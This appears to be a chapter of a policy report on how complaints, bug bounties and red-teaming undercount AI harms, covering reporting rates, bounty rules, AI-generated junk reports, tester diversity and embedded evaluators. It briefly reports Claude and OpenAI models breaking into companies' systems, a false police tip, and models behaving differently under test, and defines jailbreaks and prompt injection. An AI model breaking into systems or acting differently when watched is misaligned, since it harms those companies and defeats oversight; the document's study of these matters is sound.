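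Some of the best information about people who don't complain comes from consumer fraud surveys, which reach victims whether or not they have ever filed a complaint. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used three such surveys, sponsored by the FTC in 2005, 2011 and 2017, to calculate what share of victims had told anyone beyond family and friends.

About 45% had. Most of those complaints never came near an authority:

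| Recipient of the complaint | Share of fraud victims |
|---|---|
| Anyone beyond family and friends | about 45% |
| The seller or manufacturer | 30% |
| A bank, card company or other payment provider | about 12% |
| A Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles complaints about firms | just over 2% |
| Local police or a local consumer agency | 1.5% |
| A state or federal authority | less than 1% |

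Government agencies and Better Business Bureaus together heard from 4.8% of victims. If people harmed by AI behave similarly, the company that made the product will receive most of the complaints, and regulators who wait for complaints will see very few. The overall rate hardly changed in the twelve years between the surveys, even though complaining online presumably became easier, so convenience alone may not bring many more people forward.

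Complaint rates varied widely by type of fraud. Of the people billed for something they had never agreed to buy, 61% complained to somebody, compared with fewer than 20% of those who paid for fraudulent computer repairs. An unexplained charge appears on a statement, but a customer who pays for a sham repair may go on believing that the computer needed it. Around 20% of victims of debt-relief fraud complained to an agency or a Better Business Bureau, compared with less than 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product. An official who received a hundred complaints of each kind and ranked the frauds by complaints would think them equally common, even though the complaints would represent about 500 victims of debt-relief fraud and more than 10,000 buyers of weight-loss products.

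In these surveys, complaint rates differed less between groups of people than between types of harm. More educated victims were more likely to complain. Latinos were less likely to complain than others, though the differences across racial and ethnic groups were not statistically significant overall, and Anderson found no significant relationship with age. Fraud victims are only a rough guide to people harmed by AI, because most fraud victims can point to a payment, while many people harmed by a chatbot have not lost any money.

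Surveys are also expensive, and they depend on what people remember. Liu and Garg, whom Dai, Gradu and colleagues cite, found a way to measure reporting rates using only the complaints residents make to a city about problems such as fallen trees. When no complaint comes from a street, the city can't tell whether residents kept quiet or there was nothing to report. But after the first complaint about a fallen tree, the city knows the tree is there. Any further complaints about it before a crew deals with it are evidence of how readily people in that neighbourhood report problems.

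In an invented example, a crew takes five days to reach a reported fallen tree in each of two neighbourhoods. During those five days, the tree attracts an average of one further complaint in the first neighbourhood (0.2 a day) and 0.25 in the second (0.05 a day). If people report at the same rate before the first complaint as after it, a tree lies unreported for an average of five days in the first neighbourhood and 20 in the second. If residents drag away any tree still unreported after ten days, the city never hears about e<sup>−0.2×10</sup>, or 14%, of the trees in the first neighbourhood and e<sup>−0.05×10</sup>, or 61%, of those in the second.

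Liu and Garg applied the method to residents' reports in New York. They found that people in some neighbourhoods reported comparable problems substantially faster than people in others, and that these differences correlated with social and economic conditions. A city that sends crews in response to complaints will therefore reach slower-reporting neighbourhoods later, even if it treats every complaint alike.

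The method could work for an AI fault that affects many people, such as a chatbot on a city website that gives every tenant the same wrong rule about evictions. It can't work for a fault in a private conversation, because it needs a second complaint and only one person saw what happened.

### Does silence mean little harm?

A hopeful explanation for silence is that people report harms when enough is at stake to be worth the effort. Some of Anderson's figures fit this. Victims of debt relief fraud went to the authorities far more often than people who bought useless diet pills, and the fraud probably hurt them more because they were already in financial trouble. If AI harms follow the same pattern, most of the missing reports concern annoyances, and investigators can do without them.

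But severe harm can also take away the ability to report. People who have died can't report what happened, and people with delusions may be grateful to the chatbot. Severe harm can also go unnoticed. Two of the three companies that Claude broke into during Anthropic's tests didn't notice, as Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*. The hopeful reading is most likely to hold for harms that are obvious and leave the victim well enough to write, such as a wrong charge on a bill.

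The framework of Dai, Gradu and colleagues makes the choice between the two readings exact. Take a group's share of all reports and divide it by its share of all users. Then divide the result by the group's readiness to report, meaning its reports per harm relative to the average:

relative risk = (share of reports ÷ share of users) ÷ relative readiness to report

They themselves use this to detect harm. If a group sends 1.75 times its expected share of reports, and no group is more than 1.25 times as ready to report as the average, the first group's risk must be at least 1.4 times the average. They tested the approach on vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, where it picked out groups that researchers already knew to be worse affected.

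To treat a low number of reports from a group as evidence of safety, an investigator needs a lower bound on how readily its members report harm. Suppose a group makes up 20% of users but sends 5% of reports, a quarter of its expected share. If its members are as likely as everyone else to report harm, they face a quarter of the average risk. If they are a quarter as likely to report it, their risk is average, and if they are a tenth as likely, their risk is two and a half times the average. Knowing that they are at least half as likely to report harm would cap their risk at half the average. Mengesha and colleagues list treating missing data as absence of harm among the basic errors in interpreting incident counts. Their method yields no conclusion when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude.

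A survey can often narrow that range. For example, one group of 100,000 users might send 100 reports and another group of the same size only ten. If 2% of the first group were harmed, one in 20 of those 2,000 people reported it. The second group's ten reports could come from 200 harmed people who are just as likely to report, or from 2,000 who are a tenth as likely. A random survey of 1,000 people in the second group should find about two harmed people in the first case and about 20 in the second. The survey should also measure how serious the harm was, since the hopeful reading can hold however much harm goes unreported, as long as that harm is mild.

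A company could also run an experiment in which it makes reporting much easier for a randomly chosen half of its users. If that half then sent many more reports of serious harm than the other half, obstacles must have been holding people back. If it sent only more minor complaints, it would be more likely that most people who are seriously harmed already report it.

Neither test reaches people who can't see the harm or don't know that AI caused it. Somebody has to find those cases by examining what the system did. After its first search for break-ins, Anthropic realised that it had missed a set of transcripts, and found a fourth case among them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), software then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found the same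 four break-ins and nothing else as severe.

That result is far better evidence than the companies' silence, but it applies only to harms of that severity. When Anthropic published it on 9 September, the false tip had been in the Philadelphia police's records for more than seven weeks. Anthropic discovered the tip 19 days after publication.

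## Which flaws get through bug bounties?

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws that meet its rules. Bounty hunters have fewer reasons to stay silent than other users because they look for faults on purpose, know how to document them and expect something in return. They also get better service than most people who complain. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a bounty report within three business days. When Allan Brooks wrote repeatedly to OpenAI support about his month of delusions, he got advice about the thumbs-down button.

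A company that runs a bug bounty decides in advance which flaws it will pay for. Suppose a security consultant discovers that a chatbot's website lets one account open chats saved in another, and a hospital pharmacist discovers that the same chatbot gets the dose of a children's medicine wrong in about one of every 100 answers it gives in Portuguese. The pharmacist's flaw may well hurt more people, but a typical bounty would pay the consultant and reject the pharmacist's report.

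### From invitation to payment

Some bounties, such as Anthropic's public programme, are open to almost anyone. That programme bars people who live in countries under US sanctions, so a researcher in Tehran can't take part however serious the flaw. Other bounties are by invitation. Anthropic (2025) limited a test of its models' safety defences to invited researchers so that staff could answer them promptly. OpenAI (2026) asks applicants to its Bio Bounty, which tests safeguards against biological misuse, for their name, affiliation and experience. This probably favours people with a recognised employer or a track record. Those it accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement, which makes sense when a successful report is itself dangerous.

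The problem Joana found is excluded at the next step, scope. Anthropic's programme covers its infrastructure and code but not what the model writes, including hallucinations, harmful content and jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Anthropic gives a separate email address for such problems, but asks for enough detail to replicate them. Joana would struggle to provide that because she heard about the wrong doses from parents who had long since closed their chats.

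Marta's report has to include a working demonstration and steps that staff can repeat. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* also asks for the conversation ID, which the user gets by typing a command into the chat. Professional hunters do this routinely, but few parents would know the command exists.

Staff then try to reproduce the flaw. Marta's flaw appears every time. Joana's question gets a wrong dose only 1% of the time, so staff who asked it ten times would have about a 10% chance of seeing one (1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>), and they would need about 300 attempts to raise the chance to 95%. Yet if parents ask a million such questions a year, the chatbot gives 10,000 wrong doses. OpenAI (2026) requires attacks in one category of its Safety Bug Bounty, those that hijack somebody else's AI agent, to work at least 50% of the time. This excludes flukes, but also an attack that works one time in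 five, which would still be worth trying on a few thousand people.

If several people report the same flaw, Anthropic pays only for the first report, and only if staff can reproduce it, so the list of accepted reports has one entry whether one person found the flaw or 50 did. Well-known problems can even disappear from the list. In May 2026 Anthropic was working on a general fix for flaws in the permission prompts of Claude Code, its programming agent, and warned that it would probably close new reports of them as duplicates. Microsoft usually pays nothing for a type of flaw if it is already investigating a broad fix. An investigator who read only the accepted reports would therefore see few examples of problems common enough to need a general fix.

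Payouts depend on the severity of the flaw and the quality of the report. Microsoft pays $30,000 for a critical flaw of the most valuable kind if the report is good and $10,000 if it is poor. Low-severity flaws earn nothing. Two types of flaw specific to AI, "inference manipulation" and "inferential information disclosure", earn at most $8,000 even when they are critical. The gap is larger at OpenAI, where an exceptional security flaw can earn up to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), while a safety report can earn at most $7,500 (Briefly, *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*). These payouts give hunters with limited time a good reason to look for security flaws instead of safety problems.

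Even after a company has paid for a report, the hunter needs its agreement to publish. Anthropic supports hunters' right to publish but asks them not to tell anyone about a flaw until it gives written permission. Outsiders who want to study AI flaws therefore see the accepted reports that companies agree to release, and companies have little reason to publish the rejected ones.

### The written rules compared

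Google launched a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues among its exclusions. A prompt injection is text from an attacker that an AI system treats as an instruction. Set beside the other rules, Google's look like this:

| Programme | Pays for | Leaves out | Other route for what it leaves out |
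|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public bounty (May 2026) | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | A separate email address |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks and general breaches of content policy | Occasional private campaigns on particular harms |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | Everything else | OpenAI's other two bounties |
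| Microsoft, Copilot (April 2026) | Security flaws of at least moderate severity | Content problems, flaws in OpenAI's models | An "AI derived harm" option on the same portal, or OpenAI |
| Google, AI products (October 2025) | Security flaws and abuse risks | Prompt injections, jailbreaks, alignment issues | Reporting tools inside the product |

None of the companies' general programmes pays for ordinary wrong or harmful answers. Microsoft also runs a bounty for the Copilot built into its office software, but under its rules, flaws like Joana's, which produce inaccurate or factually incorrect content, don't usually earn an award.

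OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have different bug bounty rules for prompt injection. OpenAI pays if the attack is reliable and harms a user, and Microsoft may pay if it affects the security of someone other than the attacker, but Google puts prompt injections as such out of scope. Differences in how many prompt-injection reports the three companies accept would therefore largely reflect their rules.

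Bounty rules also change over time. Microsoft added moderate-severity flaws to the Copilot bounty in February 2025, which would have raised the number of accepted reports even if the product hadn't changed. In September 2025 it removed "model manipulation" from the types of flaw that earn an award. Anyone plotting paid reports of that type would see them stop that autumn, and could easily conclude that the model had improved.

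### Harms that don't fit the format

Marta's flaw suits a bounty because it can be proved with a single demonstration that others can repeat, and an engineer can fix it. OpenAI will consider paying for flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A delusion that builds up slowly may have no such fix short of retraining the model.

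Unequal treatment is even harder to show in one report. Suppose a screening tool wrongly rejects 12% of qualified applicants from one group and 8% from another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a hunter would need the tool's decisions on about 900 qualified applicants from each group. The hunter would have to collect all these decisions before learning whether there was anything to report.

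*Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?* (Kenway and colleagues, 2022) discussed paying for such findings. Dai and colleagues, who proposed collecting and combining reports from the public, cite it when describing a weakness of bounties for algorithmic problems, which is that they typically resolve bugs one report at a time. Dai and colleagues name one rare exception, a "bias bounty" designed by Globus-Harris and colleagues.

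Google excludes content problems from its bounty, arguing that a bounty is the wrong format for them and that users should report them inside the product, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The argument is reasonable, because a hunter could collect hundreds of wrong answers in an afternoon, and a company that paid for each would keep paying for examples of a fault it already knew about.

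The alternatives to bug bounties are weak. A user who presses a report button gets no money and seldom a promise of a reply. Microsoft's system is better in one respect, because it accepts content problems through the same portal as security flaws, so staff whose job is to investigate reports may see them.

### Legal protection and shared flaws

Testing another company's system can break its terms of service or the laws against computer misuse, so cautious people may never look for flaws. Many bounties therefore include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. Anthropic and Microsoft both offer one. Anthropic's requires hunters to avoid other people's data, do no more than is needed to prove the flaw, and make no threats.

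Anthropic alone decides whether a hunter acted in good faith, and its promise of safe harbour doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies. The promise covers research that complies with the bounty policy, which puts model content out of scope, so somebody who tests what Claude will write can't be sure of protection. Well-connected hunters can ask a lawyer or a contact at the company, but a student working alone may decide that the risk isn't worth it, particularly if there's no reward.

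*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) covers how outsiders disclose AI flaws. Dai and colleagues recommend it for its legal and policy overview and its classification of existing disclosure methods, and think a public reporting system should borrow many of its mechanisms, but they note that it mentions reports from non-experts only briefly. Since that paper appeared, Google has started its AI bounty programme and OpenAI has started paying bounties for some safety problems that aren't security flaws, but both programmes are also mainly for people with technical skills.

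Flaws that several products share are also harder to report. Microsoft's Copilot uses OpenAI's models, and Microsoft tells hunters to report flaws in those models to OpenAI. Somebody who gets a dangerous answer from Copilot can't easily tell whether the fault lies in the model or in what Microsoft built around it, and may send the report to the wrong company. Anthropic says it will never try to stop hunters from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. This helps, but hunters still have to write to each company separately and satisfy each set of rules. If only one company accepts the report, the flaw will look as if it affects only that company's products.

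### Who does the hunting

Microsoft paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers, according to *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (Abdullahi, 2026). The average was about $35,600, but it would be the same if 56 people had earned 90% of the money, about $321,000 each, and the other 506 had earned about $4,000 each. In that case, the accepted flaws would mostly reflect what those 56 people are good at and enjoy. If a dozen of them took jobs elsewhere, the number of reports could fall sharply even though the software hadn't changed.

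Even 562 is tiny compared with the number of people who use Microsoft's products. Joana's patients notice things that a security specialist would not think to test, and they aren't looking for bounties. There is more on this problem in the section on recruited testers.

Several companies now concentrate rewards on proven hunters. GitHub (2026), which hosts software projects, has created a permanent invitation-only tier with higher pay and faster replies. It cut its public rewards by at least half from 27 July 2026. A critical flaw now earns a member of the public $10,000 and an invited researcher $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). OpenAI's five-tier loyalty scheme pays larger bonuses at higher tiers.

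Bounty hunters look for flaws where the pay is better. OpenAI plans bonus pools for people who test newly launched features. Anthropic, by contrast, treats flaws in research previews and beta products as "non-core" for the first month after release. If that means lower pay, hunters have less reason to examine these products when they are newest.

Automation is changing which flaws are worth hunting for. *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026) reports Kara Sprague's view that routine findings will earn less because software can now find them. Her company runs bounties for other companies, and 68% of researchers in its survey said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties. Sprague has an interest in claiming that human hunters are still worth paying, but the shift makes economic sense. It will reduce the number of simple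 flaws that people report, even where those flaws remain.

### Floods of AI-written reports

AI has also made it easy to write convincing reports about flaws that don't exist. The volunteers behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had to disprove these one by one. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, added a box asking reporters to declare any use of AI, but according to LWN, people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans failed because people could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Curl ended its bounty at the start of February 2026.

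The large platforms also received many bad reports. Bugcrowd, which runs OpenAI's safety bounty, saw submissions more than quadruple during three weeks in March 2026, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. They came from beginners, people with fully automated systems, and experienced researchers whose AI agents had misled them. HackerOne received 46,947 submissions that month, 76% more than a year earlier, and roughly a quarter were valid, according to The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?* Rejecting the other 35,000 or so would take about 17,500 hours at half an hour each.

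Many programmes closed or cut back. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April. *ИИ уничтожил Bug Bounty. Даже Intel перестала платить за найденные уязвимости* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Intel stopped paying for reported flaws in September. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source software because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", in the company's words (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The freeze is narrower than some headlines suggested. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Google still accepts reports about that software's supply chain, and that flaws closely tied to its AI products go to a separate bounty.

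Valid reports can also overwhelm projects. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid for flaws in shared open-source software since 2012, paused because AI was finding flaws faster than projects could fix them, according to a HackerOne statement quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Curl soon had the same problem. Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that by late April junk submissions were no longer a problem and 15–16% of reports described a confirmed vulnerability, about the same share as in 2024. In May the project was receiving reports at four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg, as quoted by Willison (2026).

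Together, those figures imply four to five times as many confirmed flaws as in 2024. Better tools were finding flaws that had mostly been there already, and each fix made curl safer. An investigator who compared curl in 2024 with curl in 2026 by counting vulnerabilities would wrongly conclude that it had become more dangerous.

It isn't clear why junk reports to curl disappeared while those to Google kept growing. Curl had ended its bounty, whereas Google offered up to $31,337, which gave people a reason to submit even doubtful reports. But maintainers of many other projects told Stenberg that their reports had improved too, so better AI tools probably explain part of the improvement at curl.

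Defences against bad reports favour some reporters over others. Node.js, which maintains software for running web applications, announced that reporters would need a minimum "Signal", HackerOne's measure of a hunter's record. This keeps out people who open a new account every day, but it may also keep out a hospital pharmacist with one important finding and no record. GitHub says it still welcomes good reports from newcomers, and tells them to prepare a working demonstration before submitting.

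Companies also use AI to sort the reports. HackenProof, a bounty platform, now triages 70% of submissions without a human and aims for 85% by the end of 2026, according to CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026). Suppose a quarter of 1,000 reports are valid and the software wrongly rejects 4% of the valid ones. Ten real flaws are then missed, and no one could tell from the other 240 valid reports. If the software was trained on reports that staff accepted in the past, the ten will tend to be unusual. A company can check for this by having people review a random sample of the rejections.

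### Few accepted reports

Survivorship bias affects bounties in a precise way. The number of accepted reports is the number of flaws, multiplied by the share that hunters find and submit, multiplied by the share of those that the company accepts. Suppose a chatbot has 100 flaws, hunters submit 40 of them, and the company accepts half, which makes 20. A year later it accepts only five. The table gives three invented explanations:

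| What happened | Flaws | Submitted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting year | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| The model became safer | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| The company narrowed the scope | 100 | 40 | 5 |
| Three-quarters of the hunting stopped | 100 | 10 | 5 |

A bug bounty may accept fewer reports because the company narrowed its scope, the model became safer, or hunters left. Submissions fall if the model is safer or hunters have left. If the scope narrowed, hunters keep submitting at first and the company rejects more reports, but submissions also fall once hunters learn that the company rejects most of what they send. To tell a safer model from a loss of hunters, an investigator needs to know how many people were looking and for how long. Few companies have a reason to record those hours, since they pay by result.

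A rise in reports is just as ambiguous. Sprague told Zorz that the number of HackerOne programmes covering AI products had doubled in two years, while valid reports of AI vulnerabilities had risen by 222%. If both figures cover the same period, the average programme received about 1.6 times as many valid reports as before. AI products may have become less secure, or hunters may have had better tools, more experience of AI and better pay.

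Defenders of bounties can fairly reply that the programmes are meant to find flaws, not to measure how common they are. If one report leads a company to close a hole that exposes everybody's chats, the bounty has served its purpose, whether or not the hunter was typical. But by the same reasoning, a company can't cite a low number of reports as evidence that its product is safe.

A bounty with a fixed target can support a stronger claim. In OpenAI's Bio Bounty, everyone attempts the same challenge, the company knows whom it admitted, and a universal jailbreak earns $50,000. If 200 qualified people each spent 40 hours and all failed, that would be real evidence that the safeguard is hard to beat, while three people failing in an evening would be almost no evidence. OpenAI could help outsiders judge how strong the evidence is by publishing the number of participants and the hours they worked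 along with the result.

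## Who is chosen to test models, and what do they miss?

Companies recruit testers called red-teamers to try to make a model misbehave, whereas bounty hunters decide for themselves whether to take part. Red-teamers can find a flaw before it harms anyone, so finding it doesn't depend on a victim blaming the AI and complaining. But what they find depends heavily on their skills, languages and instructions.

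Suppose a chatbot refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Telugu, an Indian language with tens of millions of speakers. Testers who work only in English will never find the flaw, however many there are. If the company adds five Telugu speakers, each with an independent 30% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83% (1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>).

### Where the testers come from

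Company staff can test a model at any stage of training and ask the people who built it how it works. But they are likely to share the builders' assumptions, and the company weighs their doubts against a launch date. Some OpenAI staff sensed that something was wrong with the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, and the company released it anyway.

For subjects such as virology, companies contract specialists. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how a panel of experts tried their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that answers any request, then scored how much it would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. Experts can tell whether a laboratory instruction would work, but they have to guess where a novice would get stuck.

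*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2025) explains that the company decides which risks to prioritise and picks testers to suit. It therefore recruits no specialist for a risk that nobody at the company has thought of. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it acknowledged that its outside experts tended to have ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this had probably affected how they interpreted risks. For GPT-4o, a year later, it recruited more than 100 people who spoke 45 languages between them. This group was much wider, but if each person had tested in one language, there would have been only about two testers per language on average.

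Paid crowds are larger, but a few people can do most of the testing. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., 2022) reports that in an early Anthropic experiment, about 50 of some 300 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Pay can also discourage slow attacks, because someone who earns a fixed sum per conversation makes more by repeating an attack that worked than by trying one that takes all afternoon.

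Public events attract testers a company would not think to hire, but give each of them little time. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, more than 2,200 people tested eight models in 50-minute sessions, which are too short to reproduce something like Allan Brooks's month of delusions. Organisers also usually set the challenges in advance. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) drew on 26 interviews and observation at three such events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, which examines who gets to define problematic behaviour. *Experimental Publics* makes a related distinction between instrumental feedback, where participants collect examples of a failure the organisers have already named, and deliberative feedback, where they argue about what should count as a failure.

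Outside institutes such as METR bring their own methods and often get deeper access. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave some of them models with fewer safeguards and let several read the model's reasoning. It lists their subjects as long-running autonomous work, scheming and deception, laboratory planning, and cyberattacks. These priorities make sense for anyone worried about catastrophe, but testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack won't show whether it gives parents the wrong dose of a children's medicine. OpenAI separately consults a network of physicians and a council on well-being.

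Testers from any of these groups can share a blind spot. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* examined how practitioners design red-teaming data and found that their idea of risk leads them to overlook context, the type of interaction and the particular user. For example, "Should I stop my tablets before the dentist?" looks harmless until the tester knows that the tablets are blood thinners.

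### Testing in languages other than English

Singapore has run the best-known attempt to widen the pool of testers. In November and December 2024, its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised a challenge focused on Asia-Pacific. According to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), more than 350 participants from nine countries tested four language models for biased stereotypes in English and regional languages. The countries were China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. IMDA reasoned in *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* that no single organisation could test across so many languages and cultures.

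Participants produced more successful attacks in regional languages than in English. Weaker safeguards in those languages could explain the difference, but so could a larger number of attempts. If testers made 700 attempts in regional languages and 300 in English, and half of each succeeded, they would report 350 successes against 150 even though the safeguards worked equally well. To compare the safeguards, an investigator needs the number of attempts in each language, just as calculating a rate of harm requires data on exposure.

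IMDA repeated the exercise in 2026, this time testing whether AI applications leaked private data. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries. As in the first challenge, the weaknesses were more pronounced in regional languages than in English, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, and safeguards that seemed robust in English could fail when a user switched to another script or to local slang. Because the two challenges tested for different faults, their results can't show whether models improved between them.

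A more controlled approach is to put the same request to a model in several languages. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes one such exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom. Testers put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two models in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of automated grading both varied by language. Because the requests were the same, differences in the testers' skill or choice of attack can't explain the result, although poor translation still could.

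Translation is also limited by what the writer of the original prompt knows. A team in London that translates its list of slurs into Malay will miss insults used only in Malaysia. The Singapore participants could supply those insults, but because they chose their own attacks, their results are harder to compare across languages. A company that wants to find flaws and measure how common they are needs both methods.

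### Whether a reply counts as harmful

After a tester gets a reply, someone has to judge it. IMDA had separate instructions for its testers and for the annotators who assessed the testers' findings. If annotators disagree, the result depends on who they are.

In *STAR*, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) matched testers and raters to the social groups that an attack targeted. Raters from the targeted group were more likely than other raters to judge that the model had broken a rule. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) had a large pool of raters, varied by age, gender and ethnicity, assess 1,000 prompts and the images that a model had made from them. Judgements of harm differed significantly between groups, and the differences depended on the content.

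Companies often settle such disagreements by majority vote, which can almost erase a minority's view. Suppose 60% of people in one group would call a reply harmful, compared with 10% of everyone else, and the group supplies a fifth of the raters. A randomly chosen rater then has a 20% chance of calling the reply harmful, but a majority of a randomly chosen panel of five would do so only about 6% of the time. If all five came from that group, the figure would be 68%.

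The minority can be wrong, since people sometimes object to a reply because it is impolite or contradicts something they wrongly believe. But an investigator who receives only the majority verdict can't check whether the objections were sound, because the record doesn't show that anyone objected. Keeping the individual ratings, with the raters' backgrounds where they agree to give them, would at least show which replies deserve a second look.

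### Do diverse testers find more flaws?

Diverse testers can find dangerous flaws that the most skilled attackers miss, so choosing them is more than a matter of fairness. The evidence for this is strongest for language. Models fail in some languages in ways that they don't fail in English, and testers who never type in those languages can't see these failures. Machine translation makes it cheaper to try more languages, but automated grading varies, so people who speak those languages still have to check the results.

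The studies of raters show that people from different groups judge the same outputs differently, which changes how many flaws a company records, but they don't show that a more varied team would have provoked outputs that the usual team missed.

For some risks, testers' expertise probably matters more than where they come from. Whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen is mainly a question for biologists, and a second biologist from another country may add less than a better laboratory test. Skill and persistence also matter for ordinary attacks, as Anthropic's 50 prolific crowdworkers suggest, although a prolific attacker may find the same flaw repeatedly.

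A fair comparison would give two teams the same pay, hours and model. One team would be the company's usual testers, and the other would include people of different ages, occupations and languages. The comparison would count the serious flaws that only one team found. The Singapore challenge had no matched team of usual testers, so it can't show how many of its findings such a team would also have made.

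Some affected people can't take part in testing. No responsible company would ask a depressed 13-year-old to test whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had adults pose as a girl of that age, which can expose a crude failure but can't show how a real child would respond or what she would write next.

### What happens to a finding

A finding can delay a launch, lead to a new safeguard, be mentioned in a system card (the document in which a company describes a new model's abilities and risks), or have no effect. Ahmad and colleagues give an example in which testing worked well. Red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech found that the model sometimes unexpectedly imitated the user's voice. OpenAI added software to detect unauthorised voices and described the problem in the system card.

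OpenAI also left a useful record when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify. It asked outside assessors to review its experiments on how dangerous a malicious user could make the models. It recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so readers could see both.

Usually the company has more discretion. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that it reports outsiders' findings in system cards "where possible and relevant", and OpenAI decides what is relevant. According to extracts it has published from its contracts, assessors must get written approval before they publish and must keep the outputs of unreleased models confidential. If a tester finds a flaw in an early version and OpenAI fixes it before launch, the public may never learn of it. That may do no harm,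 but if the flaw returns a year later, an outside investigator won't know that OpenAI had seen it before.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It offers to pay all its assessors, some of whom decline, and never makes payment depend on the results. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post about it. Outsiders see only what OpenAI approved, so the absence of a damning report is weak evidence that no tester had serious concerns, though none of this proves that OpenAI has suppressed a bad result.

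Reviews can change what a company publishes. METR examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating AI research, then updated its review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. METR released both versions of the review and explained how they differed.

In the next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold, which METR thought the models had plausibly crossed by then. METR could publish that opinion but had no power to make Anthropic act on it.

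### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught OpenAI's models breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while a company is still training it or using it internally. It may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

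Embedded evaluators are meant to fill this gap by working inside the company. Six METR staff at Anthropic have company laptops, office space, internal tools, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place in large banks. This slightly overstates METR's authority, because bank examiners have legal powers and METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

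Anthropic's terms, which Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes, differ from those of OpenAI's four pilots. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces much of OpenAI's announcement, and Transluce has published its own terms:

| Evaluator | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
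| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto; redactions in set categories, which METR may criticise publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved employees | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
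| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | The internal workings of models | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A public report, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
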